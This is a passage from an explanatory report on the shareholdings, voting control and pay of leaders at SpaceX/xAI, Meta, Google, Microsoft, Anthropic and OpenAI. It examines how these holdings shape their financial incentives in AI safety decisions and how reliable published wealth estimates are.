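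The collapse of the talks is some evidence that the committees acted independently, because Musk had said publicly what he wanted and did not get it. Tesla's shares opened more than 12% lower that morning and SpaceX's 2.6% lower, cutting the value of his shares by over $50 billion. But the committees were protecting shareholders from a bad price. In a disagreement over whether a model is too dangerous, the directors would be opposing only Musk, not negotiating against a second group of shareholders.

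### Renting computers to a rival

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after lower fees in the first two months, for part of the capacity of xAI's Colossus and Colossus II data centres. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's first prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic is therefore committed to only about three months of payments at any time, or $3.75 billion.

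The contract quickly became a major source of revenue for SpaceX. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that one unnamed customer supplied 19.5% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That customer was apparently Anthropic. If Anthropic paid the full fee in the third quarter, it supplied about a quarter of SpaceX's total revenue and half of the AI division's. SpaceX also rents computing power to Google.

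Musk therefore benefits when a rival grows. Anthropic's monthly fee does not rise with its profits, but the company is more likely to keep the contract and sign another if it is growing, and could give notice if it is struggling. If Anthropic held back a dangerous model, Musk might gain some of its customers for Grok, xAI's chatbot, but lose some of the rent Anthropic pays.

The rental business may also make it less expensive for xAI to pause a training run as a precaution. Most AI developers that pause a run lose time and still have to pay for idle machines. SpaceX could rent the spare machines to other companies, although xAI would still fall behind. This works only if xAI pauses alone, because an industry-wide slowdown would reduce demand for both Grok and rented computers. Musk therefore has more to lose from a general limit on AI than from a delay to one of his own models.

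The contract also gives Musk leverage over Anthropic. He could withdraw a large amount of computing power with 90 days' notice, for commercial reasons or because he thought Anthropic was behaving dangerously. Doing so would cost SpaceX $15 billion a year unless it found another tenant.

### How much of SpaceX's value is AI?

Musk's fortune depends on rockets, satellites and cars as well as AI. SpaceX's accounts show how quickly the balance has shifted. The 2025 figures come from the venture capitalist Tunguz's analysis of the prospectus, and those for the third quarter of 2026 come from Gerut.

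| Division | Revenue in 2025 | Share | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite internet | $11.4 billion | 61% | $5.25 billion | 36% |
| Rockets and spacecraft | $4.1 billion | 22% | $1.77 billion | 12% |
| AI, including X | $3.2 billion | 17% | $7.56 billion | 52% |

SpaceX's AI division looks more valuable when judged by revenue than by profit. In 2025 it lost about twice its revenue and accounted for $12.7 billion of SpaceX's $20.7 billion in capital spending. It was still losing money in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, and satellite internet alone earned $2.37 billion.

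A share price reflects expected profits, though, and SpaceX has told investors to expect most of its value to come from AI. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX estimated the total market for everything it might sell at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of that to AI. Companies selling shares tend to estimate their markets generously, so the 93% is better evidence of what SpaceX hoped buyers would believe than of what AI is worth. At the February merger price, xAI made up only a fifth of the combined value, but that was before the Anthropic contract, and Musk had influence over both sides of the deal.

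Even an exact figure for the AI division would overstate how much of Musk's wealth depends on xAI's own models. In the second quarter, $1.6 billion of the division's $2.56 billion in revenue came from renting out computing power. The division also includes Cursor and X's advertising and subscriptions. A safety problem with Grok could delay a model without affecting the rent from Anthropic, and satellite customers would have little reason to cancel. Musk's stake in his company is worth far more than any Anthropic founder's, but a decision about one model probably affects a smaller share of its value.

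## What do the leaders of AI at Meta, Google and Microsoft hold?

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls about 61% of its votes. The people who run AI at Google and Microsoft are employees with salaries and stock awards, and their superiors can dismiss them. Filings describe Zuckerberg's shares in detail and give some information about the pay of Google's and Microsoft's chief executives, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella. There are no reliable public figures for what the heads of the AI divisions own.

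| Leader | Role | Share of the company | Share of the votes | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Founder and chief executive of Meta | 13.4% | 60.6% | $1 salary, plus $25.1 million in 2025, mostly for security |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Well under 1% | Well under 1% | $2 million salary, plus stock awards |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive of Microsoft | Well under 1% | Well under 1% | $90.6 million in the 2026 financial year |
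| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Head of Google DeepMind | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Demis Hassabis | Chair of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Joined Microsoft in 2024 to head Microsoft AI | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### Zuckerberg's 340 million shares

Meta has the same two classes of shares as SpaceX, and nearly all of Zuckerberg's are Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. His majority of the votes lets him choose every director by himself, according to Gerut's *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (2026). His 13.4% stake is about 340 million shares, based on the share count in Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). In October, shareholders who were suing him valued a tenth of his stake at about $23.8 billion, which implies that the whole stake was worth about $238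 billion, eight times as much as Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic.

Meta gives Zuckerberg no bonus or stock awards because its pay committee decided that the shares he already owns sufficiently align his interests with those of other shareholders. The $25.1 million he received in 2025 paid for bodyguards, home security and private flights. He has pledged 12 million shares as collateral for loans, but these are 3.5% of his holding, so a fall in the share price is unlikely to force him to sell much.

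### Selling shares without losing votes

Until now, Zuckerberg has had to choose between cash and control, because his Class B shares, like Musk's, lose their extra votes when he sells them. Meta also dilutes his votes whenever it issues Class A shares to pay staff or raise money. For years it offset this by buying back stock, which helped raise his share of the votes from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%, as Gerut reported. But Meta has bought back no stock for four quarters, because it wants the cash for AI. In the third quarter of 2026 it made $34.9 billion of capital investments and had negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion.

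He was not close to losing control. Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling Class A shares before his votes fell below half. (It would have had to issue about 1.2 billion new shares, nearly half as many as exist today.)

In October 2026, Meta announced a new class of non-voting stock, Class C. Every shareholder will receive one Class C share for each share they own on 19 January 2027. Meta can then use Class C shares to pay staff and raise money for AI without diluting Zuckerberg's votes, which removes one possible reason for him to limit Meta's spending.

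Zuckerberg also wanted the shares because of Proposition 40, a proposed one-time California tax of 5% on billionaires' net worth. It could have cost him about $12 billion, according to *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026). He negotiated for months with a committee of three directors. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August he asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, a request the committee called "excessive". On 9 September he told the directors that he would put his Palo Alto home up for sale within days. They reached a deal on 14 September, according to *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026).

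Voters then rejected the tax by 52.9% to 47.1%, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). But Zuckerberg may sell his new shares "for any reason", so the plan does not depend on the tax. He can sell 20% of them immediately and another 2.5% each quarter while he runs Meta. If the 2.5% is a share of all his Class C stock, he could sell the last of it after eight years. He has promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for the same length of time.

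| | Zuckerberg's share of Meta's value | His share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | 13.4% | 60.6% |
| After selling 20% of his Class C shares | 12.1% | 60.6% |
| After selling all of his Class C shares | 6.7% | 60.6% |

These sales would halve his loss from a fall in the share price, whether the fall came from a safety delay or from a reckless release that damaged the company. He would therefore have less financial reason to avoid either, and he would be just as hard to remove.

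The deal also rewards growth. Shareholders will receive another Class C share for each share they own every time the price doubles from $580.60, provided that returns average at least 10% a year. The new shares make nobody richer by themselves, because everyone's percentage stake stays the same. But they would give Zuckerberg, the only shareholder with a voting majority, more stock that he can sell without losing votes.

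His response to the tax is some evidence that 5% of a huge fortune still matters to its owner. In the earlier examples, a safety delay lowered the share price by the same percentage. But the tax threatened his votes as well as his money. Selling enough Class B shares to pay it could have reduced his share of the votes to about 53%, according to Meta's filing, so we can't tell from his behaviour which he cared about more.

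### What investors cannot do at Meta

Zuckerberg's voting majority protects him much as the Class F share protects Anthropic's founders. Investors cannot vote him out, whether they find him too cautious about AI or reckless. His own judgement therefore matters more, because he could hold back a dangerous model for a year while the share price fell, or release one that most of his shareholders considered unsafe.

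Several proposals at Meta's May 2026 annual meeting concerned AI or the safety of Meta's products. The results are from corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. The last column excludes Zuckerberg's roughly 3.42 billion votes from the attendance that Meta (2026) reported, assuming he opposed all four proposals.

| Proposal | Support among all votes | Approximate support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 26.5% | 78% |
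| Report on oversight of data use in AI | 10.2% | 30% |
| Data protection and generative AI chatbots | 6.6% | 19% |
| Child safety and executive pay | 3.4% | 10% |

The figures in the last column are probably a little low, because some of the shares at the meeting did not vote on every proposal. Even so, Zuckerberg's votes defeated the plan for equal voting but did not change the outcome of the two AI proposals, which most other shareholders also opposed. At least on these questions, he has not yet overruled a majority of outside investors who wanted Meta to be more careful about AI. But a vote on a report is weak evidence of how investors would react to a model that might kill people.

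Unhappy shareholders can still sell their shares or go to court. Two union funds and two individual investors sued in Delaware on 27 October to stop the Class C plan. They accuse Zuckerberg of "bullying" the committee, Dina reported, and argue that its members were not independent of him. Directors can also resist him to some extent. The committee discussed resigning, and Zuckerberg ended up with one new share instead of 20 for each old one, and no pay package. But courts ask whether directors treated shareholders fairly, and a company could treat its shareholders fairly and still release a dangerous model.

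### Who runs Google DeepMind?

Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it for many years, gave up its day-to-day management on 5 August 2026. He is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

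The practical change may have been smaller than the change in titles. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day as its chief technology officer. But his new role puts him directly below Pichai, so he now matters more than Hassabis for decisions about particular models. Hassabis presumably still has great influence over the lab's research and its view of the risks.

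Hassabis gave up his ownership of DeepMind when Google bought the company in 2014, for between $400 million and $650 million according to press reports. The founders could share in that price, but not in what DeepMind would be worth as an independent company today. Amodei's stake in Anthropic is now worth more than forty times the highest reported price for all of DeepMind.

Hassabis also leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's AI drug discovery company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Whether he owns any of it is not public. A stake in Isomorphic would reward him for new medicines, so it would give him little direct reason to release a Gemini model sooner.

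### Why the heads of AI labs can keep their holdings private

US rules require a listed company to publish the pay of its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other best-paid executive officers. The company must also list the shares that these officers and its directors own, and name anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting stock. All executive officers and directors must report their trades in its stock. An executive officer is roughly someone who runs a main division or makes policy for the whole company, and the company itself judges who qualifies.

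The head of an AI lab can therefore fall outside the disclosure rules. Meta's five named officers for 2025 were Zuckerberg and the heads of finance, products, operations and technology. The list did not include the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the company's most advanced models. A researcher can also earn more than any named officer without appearing in the filing. In 2006 the SEC proposed that companies also report the pay of some highly paid employees who were not executive officers, but it never adopted the rule.

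The rules are meant to protect investors from executives who overpay themselves or trade on inside information. They do this reasonably well, but they weren't designed to reveal conflicts of interest in safety decisions. Someone whose advice determines whether a Gemini model is judged safe could own $5 million or $500 million of Alphabet stock, and outsiders would not know.

### Pichai's awards and the founders' votes

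Pichai's salary has been $2 million since 2020, and he cannot receive an annual bonus. Most of his pay comes from stock awards that Alphabet grants about every three years. The latest, from 2026, includes two performance awards with a target value of $63 million each, according to Alphabet. He also receives stock that depends only on his staying at the company.

The performance awards depend on total shareholder return, which combines the rise in the share price with dividends. For its other top officers, Alphabet compares its return over three years with those of the S&P 100, a group of very large US companies. Those officers can receive anything from no shares to twice the target number. If Pichai's awards have the same range, their $126 million target could become anything from nothing to $252 million, before any change in the share price.

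If Google alone delays a model and its shares fall, Alphabet drops in the ranking and the officers receive fewer shares. If a law slows every AI developer, the shares of Microsoft, Meta and the big chipmakers may fall too, so Alphabet's ranking changes less. Because the target is relative, the awards discourage a delay by Google alone more than a joint slowdown. Musk's income from renting out computers gives him the opposite incentive.

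Pichai answers to a board that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can elect together. Both are directors, and between them they control 52.7% of Alphabet's votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so each needs the support of the other or of other shareholders. A proposal for equal voting rights failed at Alphabet's meeting in June 2026 with about 31% of the votes, although an estimated 96% of the votes from shareholders who were not insiders supported it.

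Page and Brin could therefore protect Pichai from investors who were angry about a safety delay. They could also replace him if they thought Google was falling behind. As an employee, Pichai has this protection only as long as the founders agree with him, while Zuckerberg can rely on his own votes.

### Google also owns part of Anthropic

Alphabet's shareholders gain when Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors in AI, grows. Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the November listing. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google held roughly 14% before the listing and that a contract capped its stake at 15%. In April 2026 Google promised to invest up to $40 billion more, $10 billion immediately and the rest if Anthropic reached certain milestones.

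If the 13.4% applies to all of Anthropic's roughly 18.3 billion fully diluted shares, Google's stake was worth about $290 billion at the 3 December price. That is about $24 per Alphabet share, based on the share count in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Page and Brin together own at least 6% of Alphabet, judging by their votes, so their indirect interest in Anthropic is about $18 billion before tax. Pichai's awards also gain value when Anthropic's success lifts Alphabet's share price.

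Alphabet's stake in Anthropic would offset only a small part of what it loses by holding back a model. If Google withheld a Gemini model and $10 billion of value moved from Alphabet to Anthropic as customers switched, Alphabet would recover about $1.3 billion through its stake, for a net loss of $8.7 billion. It would recover nothing if those customers switched to OpenAI instead.

Google's stake in Anthropic may have more effect on how Google's leaders see industry-wide rules. A strict limit on frontier AI could reduce the value of both Gemini and the Anthropic shares. Google's leaders would also lose money if they persuaded the public that Anthropic's models were unsafe, although they would win some of its customers. Google cannot use its stake to direct Anthropic's decisions, because shares held by Anthropic's business partners normally have no votes.

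### Suleyman and Nadella at Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg, and later co-founded the AI startup Inflection. In March 2024 he joined Microsoft as chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and in November 2025 he took charge of a team there working on what the company calls superintelligence. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff along with him and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Suleyman's pay and shares at Microsoft are not public, and neither is the amount he received from the Inflection deal.

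Nadella received $90.6 million for the 2026 financial year, slightly less than the year before because Xbox revenue was weaker (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). His pay therefore depends partly on video game revenue, which has almost nothing to do with whether Microsoft releases a new AI model. Amodei's Anthropic shares are worth more than 300 times Nadella's pay for that year.

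Microsoft's board has also linked executives' pay to a form of safety. In 2024, after serious security breaches, it cut Nadella's cash bonus by about half at his request. The company also began to consider cybersecurity when setting senior executives' pay. A company could treat AI incidents the same way, though a cut of about $5 million would mean little to someone who earns most of his pay in stock.

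Like Alphabet, Microsoft has large investments in other AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If Microsoft releases a model late, its shareholders can still profit from the developers that released theirs first.

### One model in a very large company

Alphabet sells advertising and cloud computing, and Microsoft sells office software and games, so a delay to one AI model affects only part of each company's value, as at SpaceX. Suppose one executive owns $50 million of stock in an independent AI lab, another owns $50 million of stock in a diversified parent company, and a safety delay costs each company $10 billion.

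| | Independent lab | Diversified parent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $200 billion | $4 trillion |
| Fall caused by the delay | 5% | 0.25% |
| The executive's loss | $2.5 million | $125,000 |

The difference shrinks if investors treat AI as the future of the whole company. Alphabet's shares fell 4% when it announced the leadership changes in August, although Peers thought the news meant little. A 4% fall would cost the parent company's executive $2 million. Investors may well react more strongly to a late model than the lost revenue would justify.

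Other rewards, such as cash bonuses, can then matter more than the share price. Four of Meta's top officers have a target bonus of twice their salary. The pay committee sets no fixed financial goals for these bonuses, but in 2025 it looked at revenue in particular. Chris Cox, the head of products, received a bonus of $2.3 million and stock worth $18.4 million that year.

Unvested stock can discourage an employee from resigning over a safety dispute. At the end of 2025, Meta's four top officers below Zuckerberg held about 413,000 unvested shares between them, worth an average of about $72 million each at $701.32, the price Meta used to calculate their 2025 awards. An officer who left in protest would lose those shares. Amodei would keep almost all of his shares if he resigned from Anthropic, so an employee with far less wealth can lose more stock by leaving.

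Promotion and rivalry probably matter a great deal at Google. By August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger models, and Gemini's co-lead had left for a competitor, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Kavukcuoglu took over during this period. He may lose researchers, computing power and eventually his job if Google falls further behind, and he might become a candidate to succeed Pichai if it catches up. He would have these reasons to hurry even if he owned no Alphabet stock, and no filing would show how strong they were.

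An employee who wants to delay a model also needs their boss to agree. Pichai can overrule Kavukcuoglu, whereas Zuckerberg can accept a large loss at Meta without anyone's permission. A founder with a huge stake can therefore be safer than an employee with a small one, but only if the founder takes the danger seriously.

Senior employees can also become founders. On the day Hassabis changed roles, DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that he was leaving Google after 27 years to start an AI company, Discovery Loop, with several colleagues who were also leaving. Google will be one of its investors.

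## How reliable are the published figures?

The figures for Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg come from documents their companies filed with the US regulator, so the share counts are reliable. Most other published figures for AI leaders' wealth are estimates, which can be very inaccurate. In May 2026, Forbes and Bloomberg estimated the wealth of the same Anthropic founders after the same funding round, and Forbes's figure was twice Bloomberg's. Anthropic's filing in October showed that Forbes's figure had been too high and Bloomberg's much too low.

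### How a rich list values a private stake

Forbes and Bloomberg both keep lists of the world's richest people. For shares in a listed company, the compilers can usually multiply the number of shares disclosed in filings by the day's price. For a private company, they have to estimate the person's percentage stake from old documents, press reports and whatever the person's advisers will tell them. They then multiply that percentage by a valuation of the company, usually from the latest funding round. They may discount the result because private shares are hard to sell, and they try to subtract debts, tax on past sales and gifts to charity.

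Errors in the percentage and the valuation multiply. If each is 20% too high, the result is 44% too high.

Every funding round dilutes the founders, so published percentages go out of date, and so do valuations. Fortune (2026) reported in January Forbes's estimate that each Anthropic founder was worth about $3.7 billion, or 2% of the company's $183 billion valuation at the time. But Anthropic was reportedly already in talks to raise money at a $350 billion valuation, which would have made the same 2% worth about $7 billion.

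Altman's fortune is an even clearer case. Forbes put it at about $3.5 billion in May 2026. A month later, a new funding round made his stake in Helion alone worth about $4.6 billion, if he had kept all his shares.

Debts are hard to estimate because private loans rarely appear in public documents. Altman has borrowed against his startup shares, for example, but the amount is unknown. The lists also don't usually subtract the tax a person would owe if they sold everything. For a founder with $14.2 billion in shares that cost almost nothing, federal tax at 23.8% would be about $3.4 billion.

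Stakes held through investment funds are also hard to value, because the fund's manager owns only part of what the fund holds. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's venture capital firm, invested $435 million in Anthropic, a stake now worth around $7 billion. Cameron (2026) points out in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that whether this makes Kutcher a billionaire depends on his share of the firm, which is not public. The same problem applies to Altman's interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator.

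### Testing the lists against Anthropic's filing

Readers can check the estimates against Anthropic's prospectus. The comparison below values Dario Amodei's 240.6 million shares at $58.90 each, the split-adjusted price from the May and June funding round.

| Date | Source of the figure | Stake per founder | Value per founder | Error in the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Forbes | Just over 1.7% | $16.6 billion | 17% too high |
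| May 2026 | Bloomberg | Under 1% | About $8 billion | 44% too low |
| June 2026 | Forbes | Over 1.6% | $15.5 billion | 9% too high |
| October 2026 | Prospectus | About 1.4% | $14.2 billion | |

The May figures from Forbes appear in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic’s seven cofounders each see net worth more than double to $16.6B* (2026), and the June ones in Inshorts' *Wealth of 7 Anthropic co-founders surges to $15.5 billion each*. Oninvest attributes the lower figures to Bloomberg's calculations. The errors are approximate, because the prospectus counts shares as of 30 September and the founders could have given some away over the summer.

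Forbes and Bloomberg both used Anthropic's new $965 billion valuation, so they disagreed mainly about the size of the founders' stakes. Forbes's total for the seven founders was $116 billion and Bloomberg's was $56 billion, while the shares in the filing were worth about $100 billion. Forbes apparently did not discount for the difficulty of selling private shares, since 1.7% of $965 billion is already $16.4 billion.

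Forbes's revised figure was fairly good for an estimate made without the company's share register. But readers had no way to know in May which list to believe, and an average of the two would have been 13% too low. Other publications also tend to repeat estimates as fact. In August, for example, a photo caption in Fore's article stated that Amodei "has a net worth of $15.5 billion".

### Musk's stake before and after the filing

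When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Forbes estimated that Musk owned about 49% of xAI and 42% of SpaceX. At the merger prices, those stakes would have given him about 43% of the combined company. The June prospectus implies that he owned roughly 44% before the listing, counting his options but not the restricted shares, so the figure based on Forbes's estimates was about one percentage point too low.

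This is a weak test of the 49% figure for xAI, though. The company made up a fifth of the combined value, so a ten-point error in Forbes's estimate of Musk's xAI stake would have changed the combined figure by only two percentage points.

The filings were also open to misreading. After SpaceX published its first prospectus, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Trillionaire Milestone Is Step Closer With SpaceX Filing* (2026) reported that Musk owned about 5.1 billion shares as well as roughly 350 million options. The June version of the prospectus lists 4.77 billion shares, not counting options and restricted shares. Adding the options gives 5.12 billion, so Bloomberg may have counted them twice, or it may have included the 302 million restricted shares that depend on data centres in space. Either mistake would overstate his fortune by more than $40 billion at the listing price. News outlets that valued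 his 48.4% stake at $907 billion made a larger error of the same kind by counting all his restricted shares.

### What tax records say about Forbes

Two companies are a small sample. Raub, Johnson and Newcomb (2010) made a much broader comparison. They looked at people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans who had since died, and compared Forbes's last figures with the wealth reported on their estate tax returns. On average, the returns showed only about half as much.

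A Forbes estimate can be double the value on an estate tax return without overstating the person's wealth by that much. Executors have a reason to report low values, because the estate's tax bill depends on them, and the law allows discounts for assets that are hard to sell or that give their owner no control over a company. Rich people also move assets into trusts or give them to relatives before they die, and Forbes may still count this wealth as theirs when the tax return does not. But Forbes can also overstate wealth by missing debts that an executor has to list.

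The comparison is most relevant to fortunes like Altman's, which are spread across hundreds of private companies. Tax authorities and journalists would have much less to disagree about in valuing Zuckerberg's fortune, since nearly all his reported wealth is stock in one publicly traded company. They might still disagree about who owns the shares in a family trust.

### Why a founder's share can be worth less than an investor's

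Multiplying a private company's latest share price by its total number of shares values every share equally. But investors usually buy preferred shares, which normally entitle them to get their money back from a sale before founders and employees receive anything. Founders mostly hold common shares, which don't have this protection.

Anthropic's round in May and June can illustrate the difference. Investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so they bought about 6.7% of the company. Suppose they alone had a standard right to their money back, and Anthropic later sold for only $500 billion. An ordinary 6.7% stake would bring in $34 billion, so the investors would use their right and take $65 billion instead. Everyone else would share $435 billion instead of $466 billion, a loss of almost 7%. Because of that right, each investor share would have been worth more than each founder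 share from the start.

Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They read the terms of each class of shares in the legal filings of 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and used a model to estimate what each class was worth. Reported valuations were on average 48% above the model's fair value. Common shares were overvalued by 56%, so a founder's common share priced at $100 was worth about $64 by the model's estimate. Some of the companies had promised recent investors extra shares if a stock market listing went badly, which pushed up the reported price further.

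A 56% overvaluation would mean that Amodei's stake was worth $9.1 billion in June instead of $14.2 billion. That correction is probably much too large. The right to get money back matters most when investors have put in a large part of what a company is worth, and Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by the time it filed, against a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. In November, the public paid $83 for shares without these rights, 41% more than the private investors had paid. This makes a large overvaluation less likely, though it doesn't prove that the June price was fair for common shares, because the company's prospects could have improved in the meantime.

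Preferred shares normally turn into common shares when a company lists, so the problem no longer affects Anthropic and SpaceX, but it still affects OpenAI. Brockman's stake is worth about $44 billion at the November price, but would be worth $28 billion if the study's average applied. The real difference is probably smaller because OpenAI is far larger than most companies in the sample, but outsiders would need the terms of its latest funding rounds to calculate the difference.

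### One closing price and several valuations

Published figures for a company's value can differ even after a listing has settled its share price. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. Cameron reported that this valued the company at $1.27 trillion, and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a similar figure. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the value at roughly $1.75 trillion.

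The difference comes from the number of shares. According to Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, Anthropic expected in its amended prospectus of 10 November to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding (already issued to their owners) after the listing. At $97.17 each, those shares are worth $1.27 trillion. ABC News's figure implies about 18 billion shares, which is close to the fully diluted count. So does the $1.5 trillion valuation at the $83 listing price in The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).

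Neither count is wrong, but both need updating for the final sale. Anthropic's fully diluted count of 16.9 billion shares, worth $1.64 trillion at the closing price, dates from 30 June, so it leaves out the roughly 1.4 billion new shares issued in November. Adding them gives 18.3 billion shares, worth $1.78 trillion. The outstanding count also rises, to nearly 13.4 billion, because the company sold about 300 million more shares to the public than it had planned on 10 November.

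Stock options and other stock awards granted to employees make up more than half of the gap between the two counts. Cameron found about 1.8 billion options and over 1.1 billion other awards in the company's filings. The rest presumably includes the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund's shares, because a company doesn't normally count shares held by its own subsidiary as outstanding.

Mixing the two share counts can be misleading. Anthropic's share price fell by 13%, from $111.50 to $97.17, but Cameron also wrote that the company was briefly worth over $2 trillion before its value "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close", which looks like a fall of more than a third. The higher valuation was based on the fully diluted count and the lower one on outstanding shares.

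The same mistake can distort a founder's wealth:

| | Outstanding shares | Fully diluted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 13.4 billion | 18.3 billion |
| Anthropic's value at $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.78 trillion |
| Amodei's stake | 1.80% | 1.31% |
| Value of his stake | $23.4 billion | $23.4 billion |

Multiplying the 1.31% from one article by the $1.30 trillion valuation from another puts Amodei's stake at $17 billion. Using the second article's percentage with the first article's valuation gives $32 billion. Multiplying the number of shares listed for him in the filing by the share price is safer than using either percentage.

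The percentage matters more for Google's stake in Anthropic. At the price of 3 December, the 13.4% stake was worth about $290 billion if the percentage refers to fully diluted shares, or about $215 billion if it refers to outstanding shares. Tables of beneficial ownership are normally based on outstanding shares, so the lower figure may well be closer.

### Prices from unofficial trading

Before a company goes public, brokers and online platforms often offer outsiders a way to invest. Sometimes an employee or early investor sells shares directly. More often, the buyer gets a stake in a special purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold the shares, or in another vehicle that owns part of the first. Each vehicle can charge fees, and the buyer may find it hard to check whether there are any shares behind the investment.

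OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned people about these offers. In July 2025, when the trading app Robinhood gave European customers "OpenAI tokens", OpenAI said that the tokens were not equity in the company. In August, it told would-be buyers that its shares could not be transferred without its written consent, and that an interest sold without it might be worth nothing to them. Anthropic has said that it would not recognise transfers it had not approved.

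These warnings protect buyers from fraud, but they also let a company control who owns its shares. They don't show that the prices are always wrong. Such a price is still a poor basis for valuing a founder's stake, since it may come from a handful of small trades, include fees, and be high mainly because hardly anyone is allowed to sell. A founder with 240 million shares could not expect to sell them all at the price someone paid for a few hundred.

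Unofficial prices can be more accurate just before a listing. The Business Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 20% in "grey market" trading, which takes place through brokers before the official start. That implied a price of just under $100, and the shares closed the first day at $97.17. But by then traders knew the listing price and had read the prospectus, so their accuracy is little evidence that prices from private deals months earlier were reliable.

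### How well each figure is known

Figures in company filings are usually the best evidence, because a company can face legal action for giving investors false information. But they may include shares the person doesn't own yet, as with Musk. Witnesses who testify can also be punished for lying, but they can give a true answer that leaves something out, as Altman did before the Senate in 2023.

Errors in the size of a known stake often matter less for judging a conflict of interest than stakes nobody outside the company knows about. Amodei would have a large financial interest in Anthropic whether his shares were worth $8 billion or $16 billion. Outsiders don't have even a rough figure for Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu or Suleyman.

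| Leader | Figure | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 240.6 million Anthropic shares | Filed | 30 September 2026 |
| Six other Anthropic founders | 231.8 to 244.2 million shares each | Filed | 30 September 2026 |
| Benjamin Mann | Anthropic stake of unknown size | Not public | |
| Elon Musk | 4.77 billion SpaceX shares and 350 million options | Filed | June 2026 |
| Elon Musk | 49% of xAI before the merger | Estimated by Forbes | February 2026 |
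| Mark Zuckerberg | 13.4% of Meta | Filed | 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI stake worth nearly $30 billion | Testified | 4 May 2026 |
| Sam Altman | No direct stake in OpenAI | Testified, then repeated in an interview | May 2023 and October 2026 |
| Sam Altman | Indirect OpenAI interest of unknown size | Testified | May 2026 |
| Sam Altman | Over $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI | Shown in court | End of 2025 |
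| Sam Altman | Total fortune of $3.5 billion | Estimated by Forbes | May 2026 |
| Sam Altman | Possible grant of 7% of OpenAI | Reported from anonymous sources | September 2024 |
| Sundar Pichai | Well under 1% of Alphabet | Filed | 2026 |
| Satya Nadella | Well under 1% of Microsoft | Filed | 2026 |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman | Holdings of unknown size | Not public | |

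## What would a costly safety decision take from each leader?

If their companies lost 10% of their value, Elon Musk would lose about $69 billion, Mark Zuckerberg $24 billion and Dario Amodei $2.3 billion. Sam Altman would lose almost nothing directly. It is much less clear that a safety decision would cause such a fall. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November 2026 that it was delaying its next model.

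### Delta and vega

Researchers who study executive pay measure the strength of a financial incentive by its delta, the amount an executive's wealth changes when the share price changes by 1%. For ordinary shares, delta is 1% of their value. At Anthropic's first-day closing price of $97.17, Amodei's delta is about $234 million.

When a share's price changes, the value of an option on it changes by at most the same amount, and the further the share price is above the option's fixed price, the closer the two changes are. Musk's SpaceX options have such a low fixed price that they behave almost exactly like shares. His delta is about $6.9 billion.

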